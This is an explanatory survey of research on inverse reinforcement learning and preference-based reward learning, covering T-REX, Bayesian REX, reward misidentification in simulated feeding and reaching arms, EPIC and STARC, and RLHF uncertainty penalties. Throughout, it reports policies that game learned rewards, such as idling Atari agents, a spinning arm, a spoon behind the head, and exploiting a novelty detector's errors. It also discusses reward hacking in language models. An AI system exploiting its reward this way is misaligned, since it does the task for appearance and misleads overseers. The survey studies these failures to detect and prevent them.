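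Their method is the first of this kind with a guarantee for noisy demonstrators. It will eventually produce a policy whose loss is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The guarantee allows for about 1.5 trillion questions when there are 100 cells and four actions, β = 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and both the limit and the chance of exceeding it are 0.1. In practice, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met this standard within 50 questions on a 10 by 10 grid, and did better than the VaR rule. On an 8 by 8 grid where the journey could start anywhere, the VaR rule roughly matched the new methods.

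A robot may also need to choose the environment for a demonstration. For example, the driver in the introduction could reveal a fear of collisions only on a different road. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then request demonstrations in whichever environment would add the most new information. The resulting rewards transferred as well as those from competing methods, with as few as a fifth as many demonstrations. They assume the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known level of randomness, and show that a wrong assumption adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall. As in Brown and Niekum's work, "transfer" means performing well under the demonstrator's own reward.

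### When to stop asking

A robot can also use Brown and Niekum's bound to decide when it has enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) recompute the bound after each demonstration and stop collecting demonstrations when it falls below a threshold. To make the threshold easier to interpret, they divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random, so a score of 0 is as good as possible and 1 is no better than random.

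On the winding road, always overtaking scores 1.1 under every collision penalty above 40, because it does slightly worse than choosing by coin toss at each step. The score no longer depends on the units of the reward, but it also no longer shows whether the penalty is 50 or 5,000. Someone choosing a threshold therefore has to consider separately how much harm a random policy would do. Random driving is a low standard for a car, and a policy that scores 0.3 could still crash many times.

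Trinh and colleagues compared their VaR rule with two common ways of deciding when to stop. The first, stopping when new demonstrations no longer change the policy, used few demonstrations in simple environments but often stopped too early, since several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. The second holds out some demonstrations and stops when the policy predicts them all. In grid and driving simulations, the VaR rule was nearly always right about when to stop and needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. The older feature-based bounds would have required between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations to guarantee a score of 0.1. Letting the robot choose the states in which to ask for demonstrations reduced the number of demonstrated states by a further 13 per cent.

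Under this rule, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough demonstrations less than 5 per cent of the time when fewer than about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven volunteers then taught it in two simulated environments, a grid and a driving task, using rewards they were given or had designed themselves. Judged by those rewards, 14 per cent of their demonstrations in the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task were suboptimal. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after seeing 22 to 25 per cent of the states, compared with 45 to 69 per cent under the other two rules. The volunteers rated the policies learned under this rule slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

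For a robot that already has a safe but mediocre policy, Trinh and colleagues suggest a different target, which is to stop when the bound shows that the new policy beats the old one by a chosen percentage. This is a natural choice when an engineer trusts the old policy, but the formula as printed works only if the old policy's return is positive. For example, an improvement from −10 to −5 comes out as −50 per cent. The target also still measures improvement by the demonstrator's reward, so a car could "improve" on a safe policy by taking the risks its demonstrator liked.

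All these checks require a lot of computing. In Brown and Niekum's grid experiments, each run took 10,000 sampling steps, and each step required computing the best policy for a new reward. This is quick for a grid of 81 cells but impractical when the states are video frames. Brown's later version for Atari games therefore learns from ranked demonstrations, so it doesn't have to solve the game again for every sample.

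## Atari games from poor play: a learned reward that favours doing nothing

Ranking demonstrations saves computation and lets a learner start from demonstrations that are all bad. Most IRL methods learn a reward under which the demonstrator did nearly as well as possible, so a poor demonstrator usually leads to a poor policy. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which instead learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

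Suppose three beginners play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and they break 2, 5 and 9 bricks. A learning algorithm that treats all three games as good play has to assign little value to further bricks. If it instead uses a ranking of the games from worst to best, it can infer that breaking more bricks is better, and a policy that optimises this reward will try to clear the wall.

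### Learning from twelve bad games

T-REX trains a neural network to predict a reward from four frames of a game. Training adjusts the network until the better of two rollouts tends to have the higher predicted return, using the Bradley-Terry formula from the introduction. Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into clips and assumed that a clip from a better game beats a clip from a worse one. In each pair, the clip from the better game never started earlier than the other, which encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. They also masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so the network couldn't use them.

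The demonstrations came from a partly trained reinforcement learning agent, saved at twelve stages, and were ranked by their true game scores. A new agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Q\*bert it scored 32,345.8, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Hero, which involves mazes and several goals at once, it scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong it did slightly better than its demonstrator, but the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner.

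The method also worked with human players and human judges, though less reliably. Given twelve demonstrations by novices, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. When crowd workers ranked the agent's demonstrations, their majority votes agreed with the true scores in 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Agreement was lowest in Enduro, a racing game, where the resulting policy scored almost zero.

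### A hundred thousand rewards in five minutes

T-REX produces a single reward with no measure of its uncertainty. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) added a posterior over rewards in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* and called the result Bayesian REX.

Ordinary Bayesian IRL needs the best policy for every candidate reward. For an Atari game, finding one took more than ten hours, so 100,000 candidates would take over a century. With rankings, the learner only has to add up each candidate's rewards over demonstrations it already has:

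P(rankings | w) = Π exp(β w·Φⱼ) / (exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ))

Here w is the candidate's list of weights, Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature totals of two demonstrations, and the product runs over all pairs in which j ranks above i. The number β sets how much the learner trusts the rankings, and Brown and colleagues set it to 1. With 66 pairs, a reward that gives the higher-ranked demonstration a return at least 2 higher in every pair has a likelihood of at least 0.0002. A reward that gives all twelve demonstrations the same return has a likelihood of 0.5⁶⁶, which is more than 10¹⁶ times smaller.

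The features come from a network that learns to compress each screen into 64 numbers. It trains on tasks that need no reward, such as predicting which action led from one screen to the next, estimating the time between two screens, and reconstructing a screen from its 64 numbers. It also trains on the T-REX ranking task. Brown and colleagues then freeze everything except the last layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of 64 fixed features. The learner computes each demonstration's feature totals once and reuses them for every candidate reward, which takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications per candidate.

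The learner draws samples by taking a random walk through possible weights. At each step it proposes a small change, which it always accepts if the new weights fit the rankings better and sometimes accepts if they fit worse. On a laptop, 100,000 steps took about five minutes.

Testing a policy is also quick. The learner runs it 100 times, averages the feature totals, and multiplies them by each sampled w. This gives one expected return per sampled reward, and the 5th percentile of these returns is used as the near-worst case. Unlike the policy loss in Brown and Niekum's bound, a return can be calculated without comparing the policy to the best one. But the scale of the returns is arbitrary, so a 5th percentile of 31.5 is meaningful only when compared with another policy's. The posterior also covers only the 64 weights, so it can't reflect anything the frozen features omit.

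An agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
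| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The effect of ranking is easier to see in the same study's small grid worlds, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is also practical. Given 20 random walks ranked by the true reward, Bayesian REX had an average policy loss of 0.006. Bayesian IRL had a loss of 3.078 with 20 poor demonstrations, because it treated them as attempts to do well, but only 0.009 with 20 optimal ones. When every demonstration was optimal, Bayesian IRL did better than Bayesian REX, whose ranking had to be created by placing random walks below the demonstrations.

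### A player that never moves

Brown and colleagues next tested whether the posterior could tell good policies from bad ones. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships, they trained an agent on the true score and saved it at four stages, A to D. The predicted returns ranked the four correctly. But the better policies also survived longer, so the learned reward might have been mostly rewarding survival.

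One test used a policy that never acts. After the player's ship takes a hit, Beam Rider sends no more enemies until the player moves, so an idle player survives until the emulator ends the game.

| Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

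Policy D receives an average reward of 0.019 per step, compared with 0.001 for the idle policy. The idle policy still has a higher total return because it lasts 34 times as long. The prior may contribute, since it requires the worst demonstration to have a return of at least zero, which rules out rewards that give ordinary play a negative return.

The 5th percentile is so low because some sampled rewards score an idle step as slightly good and others as slightly bad. At the 5th percentile, each idle step scores −0.016, which adds up to −1,557 over a hundred thousand steps. Per step, the sampled rewards vary only about twice as much for idling as for policy D, so the low total is mostly due to the length of the game.

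In Seaquest, a submarine game, the same check missed the idle policy. An idle step earned about as much as a step of policy D, and the 5th percentile of the idle policy's return across the sampled rewards was 842.5, compared with 25.3 for policy D. The idle policy's true score was again zero.

The researchers wrote the idle policies themselves, but training can also find such tricks. With an earlier version of Bayesian REX, whose features came from fewer training tasks, an agent learned to shuttle left and right between two lanes of enemy fire. It survived for a long time and hardly scored. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of this policy with those of two others:

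| Policy | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Shuttling between lanes | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The check correctly ranked the shuttling policy last, but it ranked the policy trained on the learned reward first, even though the policy trained on the true score scored three times as much. Training on a reward drawn from the posterior raises a policy's return under that posterior, so the check favours such a policy over one trained any other way.

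Two other ways of estimating uncertainty had different weaknesses. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied predictions, gave the idle policy the highest 5th percentile in both Breakout and Seaquest. An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave the idle policy very low values in both games, but in Beam Rider it rated policy D as riskier than policy A, even though D scored more than five times as much.

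### An excellent policy that looks dangerous

In Breakout, the idle policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues compared it with a policy that scored 401 after training on the most probable reward. They then ranked one rollout of that policy above the twelve demonstrations and one idle rollout below them, and sampled the weights again.

| Policy | True score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
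|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the new rankings, an engineer choosing between the last two policies by their 5th percentiles would have picked the one that never plays.

Brown and colleagues' likely explanation is that no demonstration had reached the top rows of bricks, since the best one scored only 32. The rankings therefore could not rule out a reward that favours hitting only the lower rows. Suppose the learner knows that a lower brick is worth 1, but an upper brick could be worth anything from −1 to 1. A policy that breaks 30 lower bricks has a return of 30 under every sampled reward. A policy that breaks 50 of each has a mean return of 50 and a 5th percentile of 5. The second policy's true return is 100 if upper bricks are really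 worth 1, and 0 if they are worth −1. Its 5th percentile is 5 either way, because it depends on what the learner can infer about upper bricks from the demonstrations, not on what those bricks are really worth.

The same reasoning applies to the car in the introduction. If all its demonstrators braked late and hard, a car that braked early and gently could have a low 5th percentile only because nobody had demonstrated that style.

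A low percentile is a reason to inspect the policy. Correcting the posterior takes little compute, since the features stay fixed and only the weights are resampled. In Seaquest, adding a single clip of 3,000 idle steps, ranked last, lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile from 842.5 to −578.2. But the original percentile was not low enough to prompt an inspection, so the correction depended on researchers who already suspected that idling might earn a high learned reward. They could also check the true game score, and most settings where a learned reward is useful have no such score.

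### Pretending to play

One of the researchers also played the games in deliberately different styles. In Beam Rider, the "adversarial" player moved and fired like someone trying to win but avoided hitting the enemies. The "pessimal" player never fired and steered into enemy bullets. In Enduro, one driver tried to ram as many cars as possible.

| Game and style | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
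|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider, bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Beam Rider, adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider, pessimal | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro, good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro, alternately passing and being passed | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro, staying beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Enduro, ramming | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

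Both columns of predictions rank the Beam Rider styles correctly and put the ramming driver last in Enduro. All the games in each comparison lasted equally long, so the learned rewards must depend on more than survival or busy movement.

The check again overrated survival when games differed in length. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored nothing but had a 5th percentile of 39.0. A player who shot only the aliens in two of the columns scored 315 but died sooner and had a 5th percentile of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three styles that hit the most aliens ranked highest.

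The Enduro results may also include a false alarm. In a separate test, an idle car that crept along and lost the race had almost the same mean as the good human driver but a much higher 5th percentile (−31.7 versus −113.2). If both tests used the same posterior, the human probably drove less like the computer agent that supplied the demonstrations.

### Surpassing demonstrators since 2020

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, so later methods try to reduce or avoid it. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX, a successor to T-REX that creates its own ranking by adding noise to the demonstrator's policy. This works if noise makes the behaviour worse. If a driver rams cars on purpose, noise would probably reduce the number of hits, and the automatic ranking would then favour ramming.

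*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts, 2025) used T-REX to label recorded behaviour of mixed quality with rewards, then trained policies from the recordings alone. These policies scored a total of 1,051.9 over thirteen tasks, compared with 1,026.4 for training on the true reward. For twelve of the tasks, however, the *TROFI* total uses the best result from four versions, which ranked between 5 and 100 per cent of the recordings. Any single version totals between 960 and 987 on those twelve tasks, which is still close to the 992 for the true reward, and ranking 5 per cent of the recordings did about as well as ranking all of them. The training also penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, which should make it harder for a policy to learn a trick like idling.

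A ranking requires some demonstrators to be better than others. Kim and colleagues consider demonstrators who are equally good at different things. In their test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all twenty. They also prove that a ranking method like T-REX can keep a fixed error on data from which their own method would recover the right reward almost exactly. As before, their method needs a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal.

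*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and requires neither rankings nor declared limits. Because skilled demonstrators take good actions more often, the method can use these predictions to estimate each demonstrator's skill and the probability that an action is optimal. An expert still has to label at least one action, because the predictions alone don't show which group of actions is the good one. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal demonstrations, even when just 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal.

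The learner then trains a policy on the reward −log(1 − p) and uses the policy's own rollouts to refine its estimates of p. This reward is never negative, so extending a rollout can't lower its total reward. In a game that ends when the player dies, the reward could therefore favour survival in the same way as the Beam Rider reward.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Much of the recent work on uncertain rewards concerns language models. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. A common safeguard is to lower the score when the reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several versions of this penalty from one formula:

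adjusted reward = −T log(average of exp(−r / T))

The average runs over the sampled rewards r, and a smaller T means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The plain average is 1.2. The adjusted reward is 1.06 at T = 10, −0.46 at T = 1 and −1.60 at T = 0.25, and it approaches the lowest score, −2, as T shrinks. A popular shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the plain average. At T = 0.25 it gives about −4.5, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

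Hahami and colleagues stress that such a penalty is only as informative as the posterior it is based on. Reward models in an ensemble can all fail in the same way, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

Several 2026 papers use a posterior over the last layer, as Bayesian REX does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats the features as random, to separate ambiguity in people's preferences from the model's uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses how a last-layer posterior gives the probability that a training signal has the wrong sign, which would make training encourage an answer it should discourage. If the signal is one standard deviation from zero, this probability is 16 per cent. For Beam Rider, the same calculation gives a 46 per cent chance that idling has a negative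 return, assuming a roughly normal posterior.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unfamiliar answers. They had a language model write up to 512 answers to each school maths problem and a reward model pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. Accuracy with 512 answers rose to 81.1 per cent.

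Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for penalising all unfamiliar answers equally, which can reject better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty may still do this. In one example, it rejects a long, wrong answer, probably because the answer is not in the required format, and it could reject a correct answer in an unusual format for the same reason. The risk is small on these problems, since choosing the most familiar of the 512 answers was right 80.3 per cent of the time. In Breakout, the familiar games were the demonstrations, none of which scored more than 32, so a strong penalty on novelty could have kept the agent near that level.

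## A feeding robot whose reward passes its test and fails in use

Developers penalise unfamiliar behaviour because a learned reward can be accurate on its training data and badly wrong elsewhere. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of how such rewards arise. They call the problem reward misidentification: the reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy that optimises it does badly at the task. (Cloned policies can rely on misleading cues too, as the next section describes.)

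### Three robot arms

The main experiments used three simulated robot arms. One had to move its tip to a target, one had to feed a person with a spoon, and one had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues trained a skilled policy for each task using the reward that came with it. They then produced demonstrations of varying quality by making 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the policy's actions random.

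The largest set had 324 demonstrations, which form 52,326 pairs. In each pair, the demonstration with the higher task reward was labeled as better. A neural network learned a reward from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, and a new policy then trained on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the task reward |
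|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 new pairs of demonstrations that the reward ranked correctly. Many of these pairs were probably easy. If the six noise levels were equally common, about 85 per cent of the pairs differed in the amount of noise, and a reward can rank many of those correctly just by distinguishing a steady arm from a flailing one.

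The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. The learned reward correctly scored reaching the target above folding up, but it scored folding up while spinning fast above both. The scratching arm turned its last section in circles while staying near the itch.

### Past the mouth and behind the head

The feeding reward received the position of the spoon relative to the mouth as a signed distance. Call this distance d, and let it be negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. A sensible reward for position would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. But almost every demonstration approached from the front, where −|d| and d are the same number:

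| Position of the spoon | Sensible reward, −\|d\| | Reward that fits the demonstrations equally well, d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The table is a simplification, because the actual task reward also counts food eaten, food spilled and force on the person. The network learned something close to the last column, so the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The policy still fed the person in 60 per cent of trials, perhaps because the spoon passed the mouth on its way.

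Feeding success rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with 52,326, possibly because a larger set contains more runs in which random movements carried the spoon past the mouth. The other two tasks hardly improved with more data, and success never exceeded 0.10 for reaching or 0.013 for scratching.

### Was the reward wrong, or the training?

A policy can fail because its reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning did not find the behaviour that the reward favours. To tell these causes apart, Tien and colleagues first compared accuracy on the training and test pairs. For feeding, the accuracies were 98.7 and 97.6 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised its data.

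They then used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the task reward. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the other scored 124. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, but that reward gave a higher score to the bad policy. On a simulated running robot with the same number of comparisons, the scores were 191 and 816, so the learned reward gave a higher score to the good policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

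The comparison needs a policy known to be good. Tien and colleagues had one because they knew the task reward. An engineer without one could score a trusted demonstration instead. If the new policy scores far higher, someone should watch both. A policy that has really surpassed its demonstrators, like the one in Breakout, will also score far higher, so the gap doesn't prove a fault.

### Distractors, label noise and hidden food

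Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time, starting with the presence of distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the task reward. For reaching, the task reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Faster arms happened to score slightly better in the demonstrations, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The arm never spun very fast in the demonstrations, and at high enough speeds even a small weight makes speed outweigh everything else in the learned reward.

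Removing the distractors greatly improved reaching, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Removing them did not help feeding, because the network had learned incorrectly how the reward depends on the signed distance to the mouth. That distance is not a distractor, since the task reward does depend on it.

Tien and colleagues then tested the effect of label errors by simulating judges who flipped one label in ten, gave less weight to the early part of each run, skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, or chose by the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the better run. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards that had 98.5 per cent accuracy and were trained on less data. The policies got worse even with the Bradley-Terry judge, which mislabelled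 fewer than 3 per cent of pairs and chose exactly as the learner assumed.

Hiding a relevant variable did the most damage. When the feeding reward's inputs left out the food, the policy spilled the food, brought the spoon to the mouth anyway, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. When the inputs included the food, success was 97 per cent. The set-up evidently differed from the main experiment, where success was 60 per cent. A policy trained on the task reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without that information, but it was needed for learning the judge's preferences.

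Scratching failed even with plenty of data, perfect labels, no distractors and every relevant variable visible. A successful scratch requires simultaneous contact near the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully, but choosing that input requires knowing much of the answer in advance.

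They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the region covered by the demonstrations, but the resulting policy did even worse. The penalty came from a second network, trained in advance to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, and the policy seems to have exploited errors in that network as well.

All this evidence comes from simulated demonstrators and judges, and the results are averages over three training runs. Human judges would probably make more varied mistakes, but they might also notice a spoon behind someone's head and object.

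### How small an error is small enough

Lukas's *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains when a low test error guarantees a good policy. It summarizes work presented in 2025 with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. Error here means the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the training data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

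Suppose an engineer accepts any reward with an error of at most ε. The training data are unsafe if some policy has high regret and all of its behaviour makes up less than ε of the data. A learned reward that is far too high for that policy's behaviour can then still pass if it is correct everywhere else.

For a small example, let the feeding robot make one choice, where to put the spoon:

| Final position of the spoon | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
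|---|---|---|---|
| At the mouth | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Short of the mouth | 39% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Behind the head | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is wrong only in the last row, so its error is 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, and it passes the test if the limit is 0.02. But the policy that optimises this reward puts the spoon behind the head every time and has a regret of 1.

Requiring an error below 0.01 would prevent this failure, because the learned reward can only score the area behind the head as highly as the mouth if it is wrong by 1 on 1 per cent of the data. Lukas and co-authors prove that such a limit exists whenever the data include every possible action in every situation. But the rarer the rarest action is, the lower the limit has to be. If one demonstration in a million ended behind the head, the error would have to be below one in a million, and real tasks contain huge numbers of rare actions.

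For some tasks, no training data would be safe. If more than fifty bad policies have no situation and action in common, at least one of them must make up less than 2 per cent of the data, however the engineer collects it. A limit of 0.02 can then never be enough. Lukas thinks this may be true of chatbots because a harmful answer can come in so many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. A version of the result also covers rewards learned from comparisons when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

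These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward could pass the test. They don't establish how likely training is to produce one, as Lukas acknowledges. The feeding experiment shows that ordinary training sometimes produces one, although its test counted correct rankings instead of measuring average error.

One response is to test the reward on the kind of behaviour it will have to score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper on language models, warns that accuracy can mislead when the test answers differ from those the model being trained will write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this with evidence that reward models with higher scores on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, tended to produce worse language models, while accuracy on examples from the actual training set predicted the trained model's quality much better. For the feeding robot, the equivalent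 would be a test set that includes spoons behind heads, but an engineer would first have to think of that case or train a policy that produces it.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing a learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. Watching a policy can give false reassurance because a wrong reward, like the one in the introduction that sent a car along the hard shoulder, may do harm only when circumstances change.

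Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that never affect the best policy, such as bonuses that cancel out along a journey, like the +900 and −1,000 in the café example. It then takes a sample of transitions, the steps from one state to the next, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards across that sample. The distance is

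√((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The policy loss from optimising the learned reward has a limit proportional to the distance and to a number K, which measures how much more often the best policies make any transition than the sample does. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a distance of 0.01, the limit can be as high as 1.6K. Returns in this case can't differ by more than 20, so the limit is uninformative unless K is below 12.5. For a grid of 81 cells with four actions and a uniform sample, the theorem guarantees only that K is at most 26,244.

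The choice of sample also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze to try to fool their own measure of the distance between rewards. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. On a sample of expert behaviour, Mirage was only 0.00005 from the true reward, while a reward learned from comparisons was 0.1 away. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward. The problem showed up on a sample that mixed expert and random behaviour, where Mirage was 0.397 from the true reward.

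Tien and colleagues saw the same effect in feeding. On the demonstrations, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels, with EPIC distances of 0.136 and 0.165. On states that the trained policies visited, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 and 0.130. Finding those states required training policies first, which EPIC was meant to avoid. When the food was hidden, however, the demonstrations alone were enough for a correct warning, with an EPIC distance of 0.684.

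*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds information about how the environment works. Its family of measures also ignores differences that average out over an action's possible results. For example, on the slippery grid in the section on short-sighted demonstrators, the two rewards have a STARC distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for that regret to be low. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

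That precision applies to one environment. On the dry grid, moving right is good under one of the two rewards but not the other, and an engineer would have to calculate the distance again. STARC also needs samples of what each action leads to. In a test with a simulated arm and continuous movement, sampling noise made the distance between the true reward and an equivalent one about 0.9 instead of 0, although STARC still ranked four rewards in the right order.

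Both measures need the true reward, and an engineer who has it seldom needs to learn another. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing many learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest cluster, because several methods produced similar rewards. But if every method learned only from demonstrations in which the spoon approached from the front, the largest cluster could consist of rewards that favour going behind the head.

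### Reading the gradients

Saliency maps can be computed without a true reward. For each moment in a rollout, they show how much a slight increase in each input would change the learned reward. In the feeding task, the map showed a nearly constant positive value for the distance to the mouth. For a good reward, that value would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth.

Tien and colleagues made these maps from rollouts of policies already trained on the learned reward. A map made from the demonstrations would probably have looked normal, because the reward should rise with d when the spoon is in front of the face. The engineer has to look at the map for a spoon behind the head and know what it should show. This is feasible with the feeding task's 40 named inputs, but much harder with thousands of pixels.

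A slight dependence on an input can also matter if that input varies widely. In the reaching task, the reward depended only slightly on speed, and an engineer might have dismissed this. Tien and colleagues therefore plotted how widely each input varied during the rollout. This second plot showed enormous speeds, which made the slight dependence matter.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

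Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a project by Berkeley and DeepMind, developed a method that asks people about imagined behaviour before any robot acts on the reward. Called ReQueST, it starts by learning a model of the environment from earlier recordings. It uses this model to compose four kinds of rollout:

- ones that the current reward rates highest, which may reveal that it is wrong
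- ones that it rates lowest, which supply examples of danger
- ones on which several reward networks disagree
- ones that differ most from those already labelled

The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the networks train on these labels. When the user is satisfied with the reward, a planner uses it in the real environment.

In a navigation test, the demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached a goal. The first learned reward favoured continuing in that direction past the goal, just as the feeding reward favoured moving past the mouth. The highest-rated rollouts therefore ended in the far corner of the map. The user marked them as neutral, which corrected the reward. The final agent never entered a trap near that corner, while agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75 per cent of the time.

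The user in this test was a program that knew the true reward, and the imagined rollouts could place the agent anywhere on the map. In a racing game with images, however, the rollouts were incomprehensible until Reddy and colleagues restricted them to those that were plausible under the environment model. With that restriction, a model trained without examples of a spoon behind a head might never generate one. DeepMind's own account of the method, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), lists 3D settings with more realistic physics and other agents as future work.

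Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the first of these with real people. The task was to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to supply data for the environment model, and judging imagined videos took another 10 hours. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes. An ordinary learner collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times first.

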